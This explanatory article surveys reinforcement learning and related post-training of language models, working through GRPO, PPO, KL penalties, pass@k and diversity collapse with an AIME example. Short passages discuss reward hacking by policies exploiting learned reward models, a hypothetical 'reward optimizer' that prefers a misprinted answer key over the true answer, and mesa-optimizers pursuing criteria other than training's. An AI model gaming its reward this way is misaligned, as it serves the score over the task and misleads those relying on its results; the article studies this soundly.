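# Reinforcement learning and evolutionary methods for language models beyond next-token prediction

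## Next-token prediction and the training that follows it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. During pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights so that it predicts the next fragment of existing text, over trillions of fragments. During post-training, they change what the model writes, partly through more prediction on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Evolutionary methods also use scores, but they vary a set of candidates and keep the best. Researchers disagree about the sense in which scoring changes what a model optimises, and about whether it gives the model abilities that pretraining did not.

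### The base model

The fragments are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Most current models compute that distribution one token at a time, so the probability of a whole text is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

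$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The loss at a position is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave probability 0.5 to the token that came next, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or useful. Korbak and colleagues point out that minimising this loss amounts to minimising a divergence from the distribution of the training data, so an ideal model would imitate that data faithfully, including its mistakes.

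This phase produces the base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this model continues text and does not follow instructions, and may well respond to a question with another question because lists of questions are common on the web.

The term "base model" now covers models trained on more than raw web pages. The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training on narrower, better-chosen data, then another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. The developers included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. A reasoning habit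 in a base model may therefore come from reasoning traces that its developers added to its training data. Outsiders can't check this for most open models, because the developers keep the data private.

### From a prompt to a reward

A problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, shows how the rest works. The town of Aimeville has 900 residents. 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own a set of golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 residents own exactly two of these four things, and 234 own exactly three. How many own all four? The four ownership counts add up to 2,024, which is 1,124 more than the number of residents. Residents who own two things add one each to that excess, or 437 in total, and those who own three add two each, or 468. The remaining 219 comes from residents who own all four. Each of them adds three, so there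 are 73.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave this problem to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba. They prompted it with the question and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output given the prompt. *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out the usual formalism, in which each token is an action, and taking that action appends the token to the text so far.

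A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. Yue and colleagues print a rollout that contains three attempts. The first produces a negative number of residents, and the text includes a remark on the error. The second reaches the equation 900 = 1924. The third ends with 73.

A verifier then turns the rollout into a reward. Here it only needs to be a short program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used this kind of rule for large-scale training, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, our rollout gets a reward of 1.

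The third attempt reaches the correct answer only because two arithmetic errors cancel. It totals the holdings as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Yue and colleagues present the rollout as a correct chain of reasoning, and a verifier that checks only the answer would give it the same reward as a flawless one.

Training repeats this on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. Each of the 10,400 training steps sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, 512 in all. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. An algorithm called GRPO compared each rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts for the same question and adjusted the weights accordingly, while a small KL penalty discouraged drift from a reference model.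 This training included no worked solutions. The model's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining requires a target text and is computed on every token of it. In the Aimeville case, the reward is one number for the whole output, so different texts can receive the same reward.

### Human preferences and automatic checks

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings.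 Finally, they used the reward model's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The contractors preferred the fine-tuned model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. This preference does not establish whether the model had become more capable. Ouyang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model could summarise code and answer questions about it, although such tasks were very rare in the fine-tuning data. But they also noted that GPT-3 could already do these things with more careful prompting.

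Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a post-training recipe. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, on roughly 30,000 prompts covering school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. For code, the natural check is to run the program against unit tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) makes the same distinction between automatically checkable signals and models of human preference.

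The distinction between verifiers and learned reward models is a little blurred in practice. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek uses fixed rules wherever it can, but uses a learned model to judge whether a response matches the reference answer when that answer is free-form. A verifier can therefore be a neural network and have the same weaknesses as other neural networks.

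Developers favour fixed rules because a policy under training tends to exploit flaws in a learned reward model. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training for that reason. When it later used them to make R1 more helpful and harmless, it applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but the Tulu 3 developers also report overoptimisation on their constraint prompts, where a program rather than a learned model computed the reward.

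### Evolution and self-generated data

Evolutionary methods can improve either a language model's weights or the programs and prompts it writes. Evolution strategies add random changes to the weights, score each variant, and move the weights towards the better ones. Evolutionary program search leaves the weights unchanged. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model rewrites the best ones again. The same loop can work on prompts.

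Self-generated training data are texts that a model wrote and then learns from. They include every rollout in reinforcement learning and the texts used in rejection fine-tuning, where developers sample many outputs, keep those that pass a check, and train the model on them by ordinary next-token prediction. DeepSeek put a stage of this kind between R1's two rounds of reinforcement learning. In self-play the model may also set the tasks. When an outside check selects the texts, however, the model gets some information from outside itself. In the Aimeville case this is only one bit per rollout, right or wrong. Distillation differs because it trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger model, which can contain reasoning that the student would not have produced.

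### Two senses of "optimise"

"The model optimises reward" is ambiguous. It can describe training, in which the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise expected reward, as pretraining adjusts them to lower cross-entropy. In this sense, the statement is true by construction. It can also mean that the trained model pursues reward as a goal when it runs, which has to be established separately.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explicitly distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, "if it optimizes for anything at all". A trained network might not search for anything. If it does search through possible plans by some criterion, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion may differ from the one used in training.

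*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues for the claim in its title. It defines a "reward optimizer" by its behaviour, as an agent that reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. Suppose the answer key for Aimeville had 72 misprinted for 73, and the prompt revealed the error. A model that pursued the right count would still box 73, whereas a reward optimizer would box 72. With an accurate key, both would give the same answer and earn the same reward, so we cannot tell from a high score at the end of training which one we have. In 2023 the essay's author added a note restricting the discussion to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a family that also includes GRPO.

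### Three readings of "beyond pretraining"

The weakest reading is that training makes the model more reliable. Suppose a base model solves the Aimeville problem in one attempt out of 200 and the trained model in nine out of ten. That is a large practical gain, but the trained model may have learned nothing new. DeepSeek's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is in single-attempt scores, so by itself it doesn't show more than improved reliability. Some recent evidence suggests that small changes can produce much of such a gain. In an experiment reported in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model wrote about 96% of the tokens and its reinforcement-trained counterpart wrote the rest, which recovered 90.5% of the improvement on 120 AIME problems.

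Capability extension is the stronger claim that the trained model solves, within a feasible number of attempts, problems that the base model did not solve with many more. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of samples, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. Without a stated limit on attempts, therefore, no model can be said to solve a problem that another cannot, and a finding of extension at 1,000 attempts might vanish at 100,000.

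Whether a result is new to the world depends on what humans already knew, regardless of what the base model could do. Reinforcement learning could teach a model a skill that every mathematics student has, which would extend the model's abilities without producing anything new to the world. Conversely, a search using a fixed model could find an unknown algorithm without changing any weights. Open problems also have no answer key, so results must be checked another way, such as with a proof checker or by measuring running time.

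### Counting attempts with pass@k

To tell whether training makes a model more reliable or extends what it can do, researchers count successes over many attempts. The standard measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, which solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The paper prints three example problems, with single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, a model will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

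Drawing just k samples per problem and noting whether any passed gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The denominator is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k failures. Take ten samples of which one is correct, and let k be 5. There are 252 ways to choose five samples and 126 ways to choose five failures, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. That is as it should be, since the one success is equally likely to fall in the chosen half or the other. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.41 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

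*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes independent samples and an n reasonably large relative to k. Yue and colleagues' curves don't meet the second condition at the largest k, because they set n equal to it. The formula then returns 1 if any sample succeeds and 0 if none does, the same result as the noisy method. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one lucky sample at that k can move the score by more than three percentage points.

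Pass@k credits the model with its best attempt, as picked by the tests, so it doesn't measure what a user without those tests would get. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests picked the best of 100 samples, but only 44.5% when the researchers took the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. Results also depend on the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. For one smaller model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100.

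In mathematics, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would reach a pass@1024 of about 64%. A language model's wrong answers are not spread evenly over that range, so luck could contribute much less than this or, on some problems, more. Yue and colleagues checked for luck by reading the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. This was sensible, but the errors that cancelled out in the Aimeville rollout suggest that manual inspection misses things too.

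## Theory: what each training objective favours

For each training objective, theorists can work out the distribution over outputs that would score best if the model could represent any distribution and the training algorithm made no errors. Real training falls short of this ideal, sometimes badly, but the ideal shows which way the objective moves the model.

Suppose a base model has three possible answers to a prompt. Answer A is wrong and has probability 0.7. Answers B and C are both correct and have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. B and C could be two different proofs of one theorem, for example. A verifier gives A a reward of 0 and B and C a reward of 1 each.

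### Imitation, and reward without a penalty

To see why an ideal cross-entropy model imitates its training data, we need the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, write the pretraining loss, cross-entropy, as the divergence of the model from the data plus the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the data are. The divergence is zero when the model's distribution matches the data's and positive otherwise. Training can't change the entropy of the data, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero. If the training texts contained A, B and C in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a model that reproduced those proportions would have a loss of 0.80. A model that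 put 0.98 on A and 0.01 on each of the others would have a loss of 1.40. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a model for dropping rare answers, whether they are right or wrong.

In the example, by contrast, expected reward is the probability of B plus the probability of C, so any model that never writes A gets the maximum of 1. A model that splits its answers evenly between B and C scores the same as one that writes B every time, so the objective neither rewards nor penalises diversity among correct answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many models can therefore maximise a binary reward, and that nothing in the objective distinguishes them.

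When a single output has the highest reward, only a model that writes that output every time maximises expected reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse in their paper on KL penalties, and stress that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it. A learned reward model comes close to this case because it rarely gives two texts exactly the same score. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 produces ties, so the objective permits collapse but doesn't require it. If a model trained on such a verifier collapses, we have to look for the cause in the training algorithm or the model's limits.

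### Reward with a KL penalty

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model π₀:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The coefficient β sets the price of each unit of divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

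$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

and solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal result is the base distribution with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e², about 7.39. The weights become 0.7, 1.48 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. The two correct answers keep their 2:1 ratio because the same factor multiplied both. The objective is 0.54 for this distribution, compared with 0.30 for the base model and 0.20 for a model that always writes B.

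"Reweighting" may sound like a modest change, but it needn't be. Dymetman gives a formula for the β that takes a base success rate s to a target success rate μ:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-s}{s}$$

If a model solved the Aimeville problem once in 200 attempts, ideal KL-penalised training with β of about 0.13 would raise its success rate to nine in ten. If it solved the problem once in a million attempts, β would have to be about 0.06. The ideal result of KL-penalised training can therefore meet the definition of capability extension even though the base model could already produce every one of its outputs. The common remark that reinforcement learning "only reweights" the base model is true of this ideal, but it doesn't settle whether the trained model can do more in practice.

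However, the same β normally applies to every prompt. With β = 0.13, the success rate on the problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts would rise only to about 0.2%.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues argue that the formula for π* is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence given that possibility, and then rescales the results. The base model is the prior. For the evidence, they introduce a yes-or-no variable that stands for optimality, and they define the probability of "yes" given an output as exp(reward/β). The rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example achieves that and leaves the ideal result unchanged. With β = 0.5, A then has a likelihood of e⁻², or 0.135, while B and C have a likelihood of 1. Bayes' rule again gives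 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25.

On this reading, training is a way of approximating the posterior. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove in a few lines that

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so raising J is the same as lowering the divergence from π*. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference. Other ways to sample from a posterior include one that needs no training. If an output only has to pass a check, a user can sample from the base model and throw away the failures.

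Korbak and colleagues support this reading with two observations. Maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to degenerate models, whereas a method that minimises a divergence without maximising reward works about as well as KL-penalised training. They conclude that the divergence explains why KL-penalised training works, and that "reinforcement learning" describes it poorly.

That conclusion was reasonable in 2022, when most of the evidence came from tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. It is weaker for reasoning models, because some developers now drop the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning, and their models still don't produce nonsense. The likelihood is also the developer's choice. Setting β to 0.5 treats a correct answer as evidence of 7.4 to 1, and no external fact determines that number. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance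 on choosing such settings and doesn't explain why reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

### Where the reading stops applying

As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on being correct. In the example, this model has probabilities 0, 2/3 and 1/3. It is the closest to the base model of all distributions that are always correct. When β is exactly zero, there is no penalty, and the objective no longer distinguishes the filtered model from one that always writes B.

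Very small penalties can reduce diversity. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes this loss, whatever algorithm optimises it. They name weak penalties and equal verifiable rewards as common settings in which the ideal result is concentrated. Under the formula for π*, equal rewards preserve the base model's ratios, so if it favours one correct solution over another by 1,000 to 1, the ideal result does too. When rewards differ slightly, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 in reward multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. GX-Chen et al. propose rescaling the rewards so that every high-reward region gets substantial probability.

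The model may also be unable to represent the ideal. Dymetman built a toy case with a vocabulary of three tokens and outputs three tokens long, which gives 27 possible outputs. The verifier accepts an output if its first and last tokens match, so nine are valid. The policy chooses its last token by looking only at the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, gradient ascent from the base model put 97% of the probability on three outputs, each a single token repeated. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. A different policy of the same restricted form comes much closer to covering all nine valid outputs, but it is correct only 39% of the time, barely above the base model's 35%.

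Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the pressure for correctness combined with the restriction on the policy. This explains the fall from nine outputs to three, since a policy of this form can't use more than three and always be correct. But the further fall from three to one must be a failure of the optimisation, because the three-output policy can also always be correct and lies closer to the base model, so it scores higher on the objective for any positive β. Consistent with this, Dymetman reports that gradient ascent also collapses at small β when the policy has no such restriction. Real language models can easily copy a token from two places back, so the toy case is probably better evidence about optimisation than about what they can represent.

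The Bayesian reading also no longer holds if the reference model changes during training. Suppose a developer trains to the ideal result at β = 0.5, makes that model the new reference, and trains again with the same rewards. The second round multiplies the weights of B and C by 7.39 again, and the probabilities become about 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32. This is the ideal result for β = 0.25 with the original reference. In Bayesian terms, the developer has counted the same evidence twice. The total penalty depends on how often the developer resets the reference, so the stated β no longer describes it.

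*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the base model is already capable, but the penalty can hold back learning if the base model is weak.

### Policy gradient, PPO and GRPO

None of this explains how training finds better outputs in the first place. The basic method is the policy gradient, which rests on the identity

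$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The left side is the direction in which to change the weights to raise expected reward. The right side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a developer can estimate it by sampling rollouts and scoring them. The verifier can be any program, because its gradient isn't needed. Pretraining computes the same term, ∇log π(y), to raise the probability of a text, so a policy-gradient step is a step of next-token training on text the model has just written, weighted by reward.

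These estimates are noisy. A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that this leaves the gradient unchanged on average because probabilities sum to one. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

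PPO, which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, addresses another problem. Rollouts are expensive, so developers want to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. It then maximises

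$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. The clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the token has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, so the gradient from that token disappears. For a token with a negative advantage, the same happens once its probability has fallen below 0.8 of the old value. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the minimum keeps the gradient in place so that training can correct it.

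Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch but, unlike the KL penalty, doesn't limit how far it moves from the base model over many batches. A token that became 1.2 times as likely on each of 50 batches would end up about 9,100 times as likely as it was at the start.

PPO usually gets its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the reward. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and computes each advantage from the group itself:

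$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the Aimeville rollout had been one of the two correct ones, its arithmetic errors would also have received +1.73.

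When none or all of the eight rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero and the rewards supply no signal. If a solution has a success rate of one in 200, only about 8% of R1-Zero's groups of 16 would contain a correct rollout. At one in a million, about one group in 62,500 would. The ideal policy π* could still make that solution common, but training would almost never encounter it, so the number of rollouts is a more immediate limit than the formula for π*.

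Dividing by the standard deviation adds weight to prompts on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65, whereas if four succeed, each gets an advantage of 1. Some developers leave the division out.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses GRPO with binary rewards as a sequence of ideal updates with a KL penalty, and shows that the success rate converges to a value above the reference model's. This guarantee doesn't cover how many different solutions the model still produces.

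### Why equally good answers drift apart

Huang and colleagues show that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, which keeps B and C at 2:1. An ordinary gradient step does something else. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model in which each answer has its own adjustable score and training follows the exact gradient of expected reward. For answers i and j,

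$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j$$

B and C have the same advantage, 0.7 at the start. But B is twice as likely, so its score rises twice as fast, and its lead over C grows.

They conclude that collapse onto one answer is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially, regardless of any KL penalty. This is too strong for binary rewards. As A becomes rarer, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages of B and C shrink towards zero, so the drift slows. In a numerical solution of our example, the ratio of B to C rises from 2:1 to about 5:1 by the time the model is correct 90% of the time, and to about 14:1 at 99%. This loss of diversity is serious but gradual, and a developer could stop it by ending training early. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and the optimum of the new objective has a ratio of 2:1. In a real language model, answers share weights, so raising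 the probability of one can raise or lower the probability of others.

The proposed remedy divides each reward by the answer's frequency in its group, so that an answer gains no advantage from being common. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is then proportional to its reward, which gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in the example. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, whereas the modified version covered all four and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the distance fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for grid squares but hard for proofs.

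Sampling noise reduces diversity even without this feedback. Suppose a model writes two correct answers equally often, and a developer repeatedly draws eight samples and trains the model to match them. Only 27% of draws contain exactly four of each answer. An uneven draw becomes the starting point for the next round, and eventually one answer disappears, although neither has an advantage on average. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for small gradient steps, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. They also ran the experiment with the sign reversed, penalising every sample equally. The expected entropy still fell, even though common answers were penalised most often, which one would expect to spread the probability out.

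Falling entropy can, however, be a sign that a model is becoming more accurate. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so overall entropy falls as the model gives fewer wrong answers. They therefore penalised only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model trained on competition mathematics, this kept about as much diversity among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty and allowed higher accuracy. Training with no penalty did best on test problems similar to the training set but collapsed on the hardest ones.

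### Training only on successes

Rejection fine-tuning samples outputs, discards the failures, and trains on the rest with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy training matches the distribution of its data, so the ideal result is the filtered model, with probabilities 0, 2/3 and 1/3 in the example. As β goes to zero, KL-penalised reinforcement learning approaches the same distribution.

GRPO and rejection fine-tuning also start in the same direction. If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the basic policy gradient multiplies every failure by zero, which discards it. GRPO subtracts a baseline from the reward, so failures count too. With two correct rollouts in eight, rejection fine-tuning trains only on those two, while GRPO also lowers the probability of the other six. But a baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, so at the first step the failures mainly reduce noise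 in the gradient estimate. The methods diverge later because GRPO keeps sampling from the updated policy, while rejection fine-tuning continues with the texts it collected at the start.

Huang and colleagues derive the objective for the version in which the model is repeatedly trained on its own current successes. For a prompt with success rate s, the divergence from the filtered model to the policy is −log s, so reducing it raises log s, whereas maximising expected reward raises s itself. The gradient of log s is the gradient of s divided by s, so a problem solved once in 200 attempts gets 200 times the weight it would have under expected reward, while one solved nine times in ten gets only 1.1 times. Pooling every correct output instead favours easy problems, because they supply most of the texts. Some developers avoid this by keeping a fixed number of solutions per problem.

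The filtered model also depends on having enough samples. With eight samples from the example's base model, there is a 43% chance that C never appears and is therefore missing from the training data. If no sample is correct, rejection fine-tuning has nothing to train on, and GRPO likewise has no signal. Whether repeated rounds can overcome this is a question about self-improvement that needs a separate argument.

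### Rewards for confidence and for sets of answers

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and a patient's symptoms leave a 60% chance of appendicitis and a 40% chance of a kidney stone. A model that always answers "appendicitis" averages a reward of 0.6, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its probability averages 0.52. Expected reward therefore favours always giving the most likely answer, and the reward is the same whether the model sounds certain or doubtful.

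Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, change the reward to get different behaviour. They build on a calibration reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.3, and −0.4 if it states a confidence of 1. Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The optimal policy under this reward also reports uncertainty honestly, at least when the model can estimate p.

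Puri and colleagues ask the model for K different answers in one output and give one point for each valid answer. Duplicates reduce the whole reward to zero. If only one answer is valid, this amounts to training on pass@K. In the patient's case with K = 2, naming both conditions earns the full reward every time. In a combined version, they also ask for a confidence in each answer and subtract the average squared error of those confidences from the reward.

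They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using 32 rollouts per prompt and not dividing by the standard deviation. The diagnosis task gives symptoms and medical history, and several diagnoses can count as correct. The programming task accepts any program that passes the tests. The results below are for three answers, with no confidence term in the reward. For the model that answered three times separately, the first-answer columns use one randomly chosen sample.

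| Training and prompt | Diagnosis: share correct | Diagnosis: first answer correct | Programming: correct out of three | Programming: first answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer reward, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Single-answer reward, asked for three answers | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| No reward training, asked for three answers | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
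| Set reward, asked for three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.35 | 0.49 |

The set reward produced more correct diagnoses per set than ordinary sampling but a less accurate first answer, as one would expect from the objective. The model also used 677 tokens per set instead of 1,191, because it reasoned once for all three diagnoses.

Some of these gains are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Puri and colleagues report 0.68 instead of 0.79 for sets of three diagnoses on 5,000 evaluation questions. If 0.68 is correct, the advantage over asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses almost disappears. In programming, the single-answer model may have been a weak comparison, because it did worse on its first answer than a model with no reward training that was asked for three. The diversity measure also counts two programs as different if their syntax trees differ, even if they solve the problem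 the same way. In the paper's printed example, the first and third programs both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths.

The calibration results are clearer. On diagnosis, adding the confidence term to the single-answer reward cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.34 to 0.02 and raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.55. But training didn't reach the ideal result on a harder task, in which the researchers removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer a question. The set-trained model had a gap of 0.31 on its first answer, against 0.13 for the single-answer model with the same kind of reward. The set-trained model tended to give confidences that added up to one, although its set contained the correct answer less than 30% of the time. A lower total would have earned more reward, but training didn't correct this.

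## Theory: can a model improve by training on its own output?

When no sampled rollout is correct, neither GRPO nor rejection fine-tuning has anything to reinforce. Some researchers infer that a model can't learn anything from its own output that it couldn't already do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning raises the probability only of outputs that the model samples.
2. The first samples come from the base model, and all later ones come from models trained on earlier samples.
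3. Therefore an output that the base model never produces never becomes more likely, and nothing new can appear.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's support on a prompt as the set of correct outputs to which the model gives a probability above zero. It argues, in a theorem, that the trained model's support always lies inside the base model's. A corollary is that the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's as the number of attempts, k, grows without limit.

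The theorem holds in every round of training if an output's probability is exactly zero and each update affects only the outputs sampled for it, but real language models meet neither condition.

### Rare outputs and impossible ones

A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite string therefore has a nonzero probability, so the base model's support (the set of outputs it can produce) contains every correct answer. With unlimited attempts, both models have a success rate of 1, and the corollary reduces to 1 ≤ 1. Some sampling settings give the rarest tokens zero probability, but developers can turn these settings off during training.

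Wu and colleagues acknowledge the point about the softmax, and they offer a second theorem about effective support, meaning correct outputs above some small cutoff such as one in 10,000. It limits the probability that one further update can give to any correct output y below the cutoff:

$$\pi'(y)\le\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,e^{b}\,\big(\tau+\sqrt{2\delta}\big)$$

γ is the share of probability that comes from a separate exploration method, τ is the cutoff, δ is the maximum allowed divergence of the current policy from the base model, and b is 1/β, where β is the penalty coefficient. The conclusion is that rare solutions stay rare when γ, b and δ are small.

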